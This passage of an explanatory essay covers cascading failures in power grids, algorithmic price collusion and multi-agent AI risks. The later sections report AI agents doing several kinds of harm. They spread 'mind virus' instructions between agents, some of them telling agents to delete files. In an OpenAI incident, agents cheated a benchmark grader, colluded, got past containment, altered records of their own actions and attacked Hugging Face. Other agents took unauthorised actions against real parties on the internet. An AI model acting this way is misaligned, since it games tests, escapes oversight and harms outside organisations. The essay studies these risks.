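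If the inverters had different thresholds, the same million devices would solve the problem instead. The first 100,000 to disconnect would remove 1 gigawatt, the frequency would stop rising, and the other 900,000 would stay connected. Germany chose roughly this remedy in a 2012 regulation, which required several hundred thousand larger installations to be refitted so that they would disconnect at different frequencies or reduce their output gradually. The inverters did not have to communicate with one another or with a central controller.

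Sceptics can fairly count this as a success, since engineers calculated the danger and removed it in time. But the frequency in part of the European grid had already risen well above 50.2 hertz during a disturbance in November 2006, when Germany had much less solar power. The rule was harmless at first and became dangerous as people installed more devices that followed it, which no single owner could have noticed from his own panels.

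### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12.33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and mainland Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout for more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout of its kind, because the cause was excessive voltage (*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026).

Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage, so generators and devices called shunt reactors absorb the excess. Lines that carry little current also tend to raise the voltage.

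That morning, power flows in the grid began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators calmed the oscillations by following an agreed procedure. This reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dropped during the oscillations, and staff had to reconnect these by hand. At 12.32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

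The collapse then took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts are lost in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts are lost across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

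Generators disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment. But a generator that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power and leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage for the remaining generators. So each disconnection made the next more likely. The automatic defences began cutting off customers. This can correct a shortage of power, but it could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

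Spain's grid had a narrow safety margin. Its rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. The top of the permitted range was therefore at most about 1 per cent below the level at which generators could start to disconnect. With a wider margin, the first disconnection might have stayed a local fault. In terms of the first model, a grid's R rises as its safety margins shrink.

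The blackout also revived an argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the government and some experts rejected the claim that renewables had exposed the grid to a blackout. The experts' findings don't settle the argument. Many renewable generators ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage, but conventional generators, which were supposed to help control voltage, did not do so effectively. ENTSO-E names no single root cause.

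The collapse was only partly a case of devices failing together while doing what they were meant to do. Some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and many generators' protection settings did not match the requirements or the needs of the grid. Better compliance would have helped. But the rules did not specify how quickly conventional generators had to respond to changes in voltage, and generators faced no penalty for responding badly, so a generator could do what its owner wanted and the rules required and still contribute to the collapse.

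The failure stayed mostly within Spain and Portugal. A small area of France was briefly affected, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance because the connecting lines disconnected. That protected France but left Spain and Portugal without most outside help at the worst moment. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

### A smart grid run by AI agents

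The Iberian generators followed fairly simple rules. In a future smart grid, AI agents might also trade electricity and decide when homes use it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, explores such a grid in a hypothetical scenario.

The scenario contains four patterns. First, trading agents imitate one another or react alike, which makes prices volatile. Second, agents collude in the energy market without an explicit agreement. Third, different kinds of agents interact in ways that make the market chaotic. Fourth, agents develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. The third pattern is a reason not to assume that a mixture of agents is always safer than identical ones, since differences between agents can also be destabilising.

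Price swings could become a problem for the grid itself. If 400,000 home batteries, each supplying 5 kilowatts, ran on one company's software and stopped selling at the same price, the grid would lose 2 gigawatts at once, about as much as Spain lost in the first three disconnections. A well-run grid with enough reserves could cope with this, and the company could make the batteries stop at slightly different prices. The danger depends on whether anyone has worked out the batteries' combined output before the price reaches that level.

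### Does bad behaviour spread between AI agents?

Trading programs affect one another through prices, and generators through voltages. AI agents can also pass on ideas. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, tested whether a goal or belief could spread from agent to agent because each one that adopted it tried to convert others. They created these "mind viruses" by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a set of instructions and keeping the versions that spread best.

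In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One of them carried the virus and could only send messages. Some viruses were harmless, such as a passion for whales, and others promoted one country's dominance or AI supremacy over humans. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the whale virus, and in one run they set the project aside to plan software for translating whale calls. The AI-supremacy virus spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one colleague, the virus rarely spread any further.

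The second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the conversation, so a virus could survive only in files they kept. If a carrier converts a share p of the agents it meets, the virus tends to spread exponentially when each carrier meets more than 1/p others. This is the first model with R equal to p times the number of agents each carrier meets.

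Some of these viruses were meant to make agents do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency or delete a user's files. Carriers that had copied the virus into the file containing their basic instructions converted 55 per cent of the agents they met, so two meetings each would be enough for exponential spread. Carriers that had stored it in another file converted only 17 per cent and would need about six meetings each. The rates held fairly steady along the chain, mainly because the viruses included instructions to copy them word for word. Beliefs were harder to preserve because agents retold them in their own words. A message about American dominance ended up as one about the computer system the agents were running on.

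A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the viruses almost completely. It still worked after the researchers tried to develop viruses that could get past it, and some warned agents even persuaded carriers to remove the virus from their files. Agents with work to do were also less likely to spread a virus, often because they got distracted and forgot to pass it on. In a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the researchers' method produced a successful virus only when the virus also used ordinary malicious software. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start a virus but none that spread very successfully.

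The researchers call the danger "real but currently limited", which fits these results. It may not stay limited. Once many agents carry a virus, people may have to reset most of them at once to keep it from returning. The experiments may also have overstated the danger in some ways and understated it in others. The agents had little else to attend to and could rewrite their own basic instructions, which probably made infection easier. But the researchers developed their viruses mainly against two models and gave the viruses little time to spread. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that the weak spread may be partly due to the difficulty of simulating ideas that would arise naturally among agents.

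A warning also helps most when an agent can recognise an attempt to convert it. Wu and colleagues tested a less obvious route by giving agents a record of harmful work in progress, produced by a modified model, and telling them to continue it. In 20 scenarios, agents on four model set-ups took the harmful action in 40 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent when they had a normal task. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to take it than when somebody asked them for it directly. So an agent that would hardly ever start something harmful may continue it because it looks like established work.

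If every agent handed such work to two others, these rates would give an R between 0.8 and 1.9, so a cascade could either die out (R below 1) or grow (R above 1). Wu and colleagues caution against this kind of calculation. They constructed the harmful records themselves and measured whether agents acted on them, not whether agents would pass them on. They did not observe a self-sustaining cascade.

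Behaviour can also worsen without anyone promoting a bad idea. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that ordinary agents drifted towards anti-social behaviour in repeated three-player games that set self-interest against the common good. Reinforcing the model's existing traits reduced the drift, but repeating the agents' original instructions often increased it. The simple defence against mind viruses may therefore not work for agents that learn bad habits from competing with one another.

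Agents can also go wrong together without influencing one another. Anderson points out that many agents may share an environment, such as a company's entire codebase or a popular website. If something in that environment makes one agent go wrong, it may do the same to every other agent that reads it. A firewall between the agents would not help, because the failure doesn't spread from one to another.

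### Similarity, speed and missing buffers

Investigators study famous crashes and blackouts much more closely than failures that stayed small. The famous cases therefore show what turned small failures into large ones, but not how often failures spread.

Missing buffers best explain when a local failure spreads. The fund company had sold 75,000 contracts before, and Sarao had already placed sham orders, without causing a crash. On 6 May, most of the standing buy orders had gone before the crash began. Spain lost its first 355 megawatts of generation when the voltage was already high and many of the shunt reactors that could have lowered it were disconnected. The trigger is therefore often the least informative part of an investigation. Measuring the buffers, such as the number of willing buyers or the distance from a voltage limit, gives better warning than counting past failures.

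Similar agents can all fail together without one failure causing the next. The German inverters would all have responded to the same frequency, even if none had affected another before then. But similarity is harmful only if the shared response makes the original problem worse. Computers that all send less data when a network is congested relieve the congestion, whereas the AI agents that all kept requesting places in a full job queue overloaded it further.

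The speed of a failure matters only relative to how fast it can be corrected. The E-Mini fell too fast for any person to react, but the exchange's software reacted in time. In Spain, the voltage rose within seconds while staff were connecting reactors by hand. In systems this fast, people have to decide in advance what will trigger a halt and what it will cover, because they won't have time once the failure has begun. In a slower system they can decide during the failure, but only if somebody is watching the whole system.

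Harmful similarity is the hardest of the three for an individual owner to detect. A bank can count its reserves and an exchange can time its halts, but the owner of one inverter, battery or AI assistant doesn't know how many others will do the same thing at the same time. Manufacturers, model developers and grid operators are better placed to find out, and Germany's refitting of its inverters shows that they can act before a failure. The refit required a public record of the installations and a government that could order changes to all of them, and nobody keeps a comparable record of AI agents.

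## Can separate agents organise themselves against their instructions?

For years, economists have studied a mild version of this question, in which pricing programs that never communicate end up charging high prices. In a much more serious case in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart jointly attacked another company.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms left their prices to programs that learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. For each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, it estimated how much each of its own 15 prices would earn in the long run, which makes 3,375 estimates. After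 every period it corrected the estimate for the price it had just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α is how fast the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives future profits. In the main experiment α was 0.15, so each correction moved an estimate 15 per cent of the way towards the value implied by the latest result. The programs began by choosing prices at random, then chose the price with the highest estimate more and more often.

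Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0 is what the firms would make under ordinary competition and 1 is what they would make if they set prices together as a monopoly. Two programs reached 0.85 on average over 1,000 runs. At that level, a firm that would earn 100 euros a day under competition and 200 under monopoly would earn 185. Three programs reached 0.64 and four reached 0.56. In early laboratory experiments, human sellers rarely kept prices high in groups of three and almost never in groups of four, although people were better at it in some later experiments.

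To check whether the high prices might only mean that the programs had learned badly, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, then let it choose freely again. Where both had settled on a price of 1.78, with costs of 1, the other program cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Undercutting lowered a program's long-run profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers made the programs give so little weight to future profits that later punishment hardly mattered, the score fell to 0.16, and most of that could come from having only 15 prices to choose from. The programs had learned to punish each other for competing, though nobody had told them to and they could communicate only through prices.

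The main criticism is that real firms may not use programs like these. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and the collusion disappears if the programs keep experimenting enough. The programs also learn slowly. With one typical setting, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or more than a year and a half at one price change a minute. Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose slow learners, and point out that prices start rising much earlier. A firm could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation, but the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market.

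### What happened at the petrol stations

The German petrol stations are better evidence about real markets. The stations did not disclose whether they used pricing software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from their behaviour. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to the oil price and the local weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these four patterns changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software became widely available.

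Stations that buy such software may differ from the others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's decision from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software, since a brand's headquarters is less likely to be reacting to conditions on one street. In a summary of the study, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the average rise in margins at about 15 per cent. Stations without a local competitor saw no such rise. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent. (The 28 per cent that Hammond and colleagues cite for competing pairs matches an earlier version of the study.)

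This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, stations with no competitor, or with a competitor that had no software, should have gained too. Where every station used the software, stations also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but no more likely to respond to a price rise.

The study can't show whether the programs were separate, because Assad and colleagues could not see which software each station used. Two competitors might have bought the same program from the same supplier, which could then have linked them by feeding both stations' data into one system. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any station or supplier. They want competition authorities to take a census of the software, which would help settle the question.

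### High prices without threats

Newer research has made collusion harder to define. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) examines programs that reach high prices without punishing each other. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes one such result. One firm uses a program that does about as well over time as the best fixed price would have, the other simply maximises its own revenue, and prices end up close to the monopoly level.

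Much simpler programs can have the same effect, according to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026). For example, a program might ignore competitors' prices when it estimates demand. Suppose two cafés both happen to raise the price of a coffee from 3 euros to 3.30 in the same week. Neither loses many customers, because the other has become more expensive too. If each café's program looks only at its own price, it underestimates how many customers a price rise would drive away, and raises the price again. Customers end up paying as much as they would if the cafés had colluded, even though the programs only made the same mistake.

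Clark and Ershov suggest regulating pricing programs by testing them in simulations and flagging any that punish price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that such tests can miss programs that get stuck at high prices without punishing anyone. It adds that high prices are generally lawful if the programs never communicate, because the legal definition of collusion requires an agreement.

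*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most of this research covers only two firms. Collusion usually gets harder as the number of firms grows. The pricing programs also weren't disobeying their owners, who wanted profits and got them. The same is true of the agents in Anthropic's pricing game, which agreed on minimum prices after being told to maximise profit. Pricing research therefore shows that separate programs can coordinate without being told to, but not that they will do so against their principals' wishes.

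### How 1,200 isolated agents formed a group

The OpenAI agents did act against their instructions. On 7 and 8 July 2026 the company started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a particular weakness to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

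The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them are researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is at the AI safety group Redwood Research. They trace the group's origin to a flaw in the test. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used. One found that it could leave messages there and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.

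Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But they concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated grader would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They wanted a way to fool the grader that would work for all their different tasks. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks.

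Having this problem in common made cooperation easy, because an agent could share a discovery without lowering its own score. In Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, by contrast, only one agent could succeed, and the agents sabotaged one another.

Sharing also made up for poor teamwork. Suppose each of 300 agents has a 1 per cent chance of finding something useful. If they work alone, about three of them benefit. If they share what they find, there is a 95 per cent chance that all 300 benefit, because only one has to succeed. Copies of one model tend to try the same things, which lowers that chance, but a large group that shares its results can still succeed when a great many of its attempts fail.

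### Coordinators, rules and sacrifices

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same impossible task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes. The newcomer decided to delegate rather than do everything itself, and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer. But the group had several managers and no central controller. The newcomer issued only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

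The agents also developed rules for shared resources. They used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and made an "owner" responsible for each resource. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what agents had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who they were.

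Agents followed these rules sensibly in many cases, but not always. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and then went ahead. Others overwrote shared work despite a HOLD.

Some agents risked their own tasks for the group by running experiments that could crash their software or make their task impossible to complete. They wanted to learn how the grader worked, or whether they could replace the practice programs with easier ones. Some agents looked for volunteers with little budget left. One volunteer still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

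The sacrifices were less impressive than they sound, because many volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had already seen their hidden code and believed that the grader would disqualify them for it. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt because the attempt might spoil its own result. However, many agents shared tools and discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some described this as altruistic.

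### Why agents joined the attack

The attack began because agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the grader worked. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers and another confirmed that it worked. Participation among agents on the board then quickly rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent of the 533 active there at the time. During the incident, agents got past controls meant to contain them, and some altered parts of the records of their own actions.

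Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
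| Resetting the practice program in their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents therefore expected to gain something for their own tasks, and only a quarter were following an assignment or a division of labour. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent dismissed its doubts with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

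The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. In another case, an agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access and asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. No agent tried to alert a human, although between three and six considered it.

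The group did not last long. Early on 12 July many of its members, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had good access to the evidence. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in those records. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

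But the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, far too little to read everything, so most of the analysis was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Their analysis may have made the group look better organised or better intentioned than it was. Nobody checked the classification of reasons in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

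OpenAI also set the period and agreed the list of questions. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and their remit did not cover how its behaviour had arisen in training. The basic facts, such as the number of messages and the spread of the attack, are therefore better established than the explanations.

### Bad agents or a bad group?

Under the replacement test, the incident as a whole was not an emergent failure in the strict sense, because it depended on the agents' own faults. If every agent had perfectly served OpenAI, those with impossible tasks would have reported the problem or accepted a low score. A message board would have done no harm, and no agent would have attacked Hugging Face.

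The test doesn't show how much the group added to those faults. On one reading, it added little, because these agents were already inclined to cheat and the board merely brought them together. As Anderson points out, they mostly found the board while looking for ways around their tasks, so they were not a fair sample. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so no more than about 6 per cent used the board. That doesn't prove that most agents would have behaved well, though, since many of the others could solve their tasks or never came across the board.

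Training may explain both the cheating and the cooperation. OpenAI's technical report concluded that the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another, according to Situational Intelligence's *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of the news coverage. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the writer Cal Newport reports the view that agents tuned for cooperation were somewhat likely to communicate.

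On the other reading, the group made the agents more dangerous. It gave them new aims, and hundreds left other projects to work on the attack. It gave them a justification, since an agent with doubts could see that its peers were going ahead. It also gave them abilities. One agent found login details and later a way to extract data, another confirmed that the method worked, and a third used the group's progress to get deeper into the company's systems. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, would probably not have achieved some of the group's results.

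An experiment could distinguish between the two readings. OpenAI could give the same tasks to agents running the same model in a sealed environment with an imitation of an outside company, and give only half of them a message board. Suppose that 30 in 1,000 agents without a board try to break into the company. If about 30 in 1,000 agents with a board also try, the group adds ability but does not make agents more willing to attack. If 600 in 1,000 try, the group does make them more willing.

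An even more informative experiment would place agents with solvable tasks, which have no reason to cheat, on a board full of cheats. If they keep to their tasks, developers should concentrate on removing the inclination to cheat. If they start cheating too, a model could pass every test when run alone and still become dangerous among other agents. The existing records can't settle this because the investigators' main dataset contains only agents that used the board. But they could at least show which agents had thought of attacking outsiders before reading their first message.

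The present evidence supports a mixture of the two readings. The agents' inclinations alone can't easily explain why participation jumped suddenly from 20 to over 90 per cent, because those inclinations had not changed overnight. But other agents had shown that the attack could work, which may have persuaded more agents that it was acceptable, or only that it was worth their time.

### A weaker case in Britain

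Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test 122 times, and in 10 runs agents also took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to passages from its technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the actions failed and did no known harm.

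Some of these agents made use of one another. Anderson reports that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. OpenAI (2026) reports that in one run, GPT-5.6 Sol used login details that another company's agent had left in public. This suggests that agents from competing developers can help one another by accident, without any agreement. The institute had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, so some of the actions may reflect unclear instructions.

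### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of agents acting against their instructions will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection, and concedes that the evidence from the OpenAI incident is mixed.

An agent has reason to start such a group when it can't reach its goal alone. Agents with ambitious goals are more likely to get stuck and look for help, because they need more computing power, skill and access than they have. But an agent with a small, impossible goal has as much reason to recruit others as one whose goal is to take over a company. The OpenAI agents got stuck and looked for help because their tasks were faulty, not because their goals were too ambitious.

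Anderson expects this to change as agents improve and only the most ambitious goals remain out of reach. How soon that happens depends on how common each kind of goal is. Suppose 10,000 agents have modest goals and 2 per cent of them get stuck, while 10 agents have ambitious goals and nine get stuck. Then 200 agents with modest goals and nine with ambitious goals are looking for help. The ambitious agents would be the majority of those looking for help only if fewer than 0.09 per cent of the modest ones got stuck. Faulty tests and missing passwords alone might keep the rate above that.

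Drift happens within a group. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, those with more ambitious goals will want more influence and try harder to convert others, so the group's aims should gradually become more ambitious. This did not happen at OpenAI. The group's aim was still to pass a test, even as its methods escalated from asking for help to attacking a company. When the search of Hugging Face's systems found nothing that would help pass the test, the main coordinator lost interest in the attack.

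Four or five days may be too short for drift to show. The need to recruit others also works against drift, because an agent can recruit others only to something they want, and agents that want to pass a test have little reason to adopt a grander plan. Anderson considers it unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones. In the experiments on mind viruses, the message about American dominance did not become more ambitious as agents retold it. But the escalation of methods is worrying even without drift, because Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion whether the agents wanted power or a better score.

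If people keep shutting down rogue groups, selection favours the most persistent and best hidden ones. Anderson expects these groups to be more ambitious as well. This is doubtful, because a group might be very persistent about something trivial, such as keeping its message board.

The history of the boards also fits selection less well than it first appears to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used an earlier board, and that an alert on 27 June led staff to it. The staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July the company cut off the agents' ability to post. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes the agents as persistent because they then set up a new board. But Wijk and colleagues' account suggests that the agents in the July runs reinvented the board, because the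 same kind of model had met the same kind of obstacle. OpenAI had erased the old messages before it started those runs, no group had survived the shutdown, and the founder of the main board came up with the idea while looking for a way to cheat.

Selection could still work through training. OpenAI's agents had been using such boards during training since May, and if those that did so scored better, training would have strengthened the habit. Accounts of the incident will probably also end up in the training data for later models. Anderson doesn't expect a single incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated ones could make each generation of models more likely to form such groups. Developers could test this by giving successive models the same impossible tasks and a place to leave messages, and recording how many start to organise.
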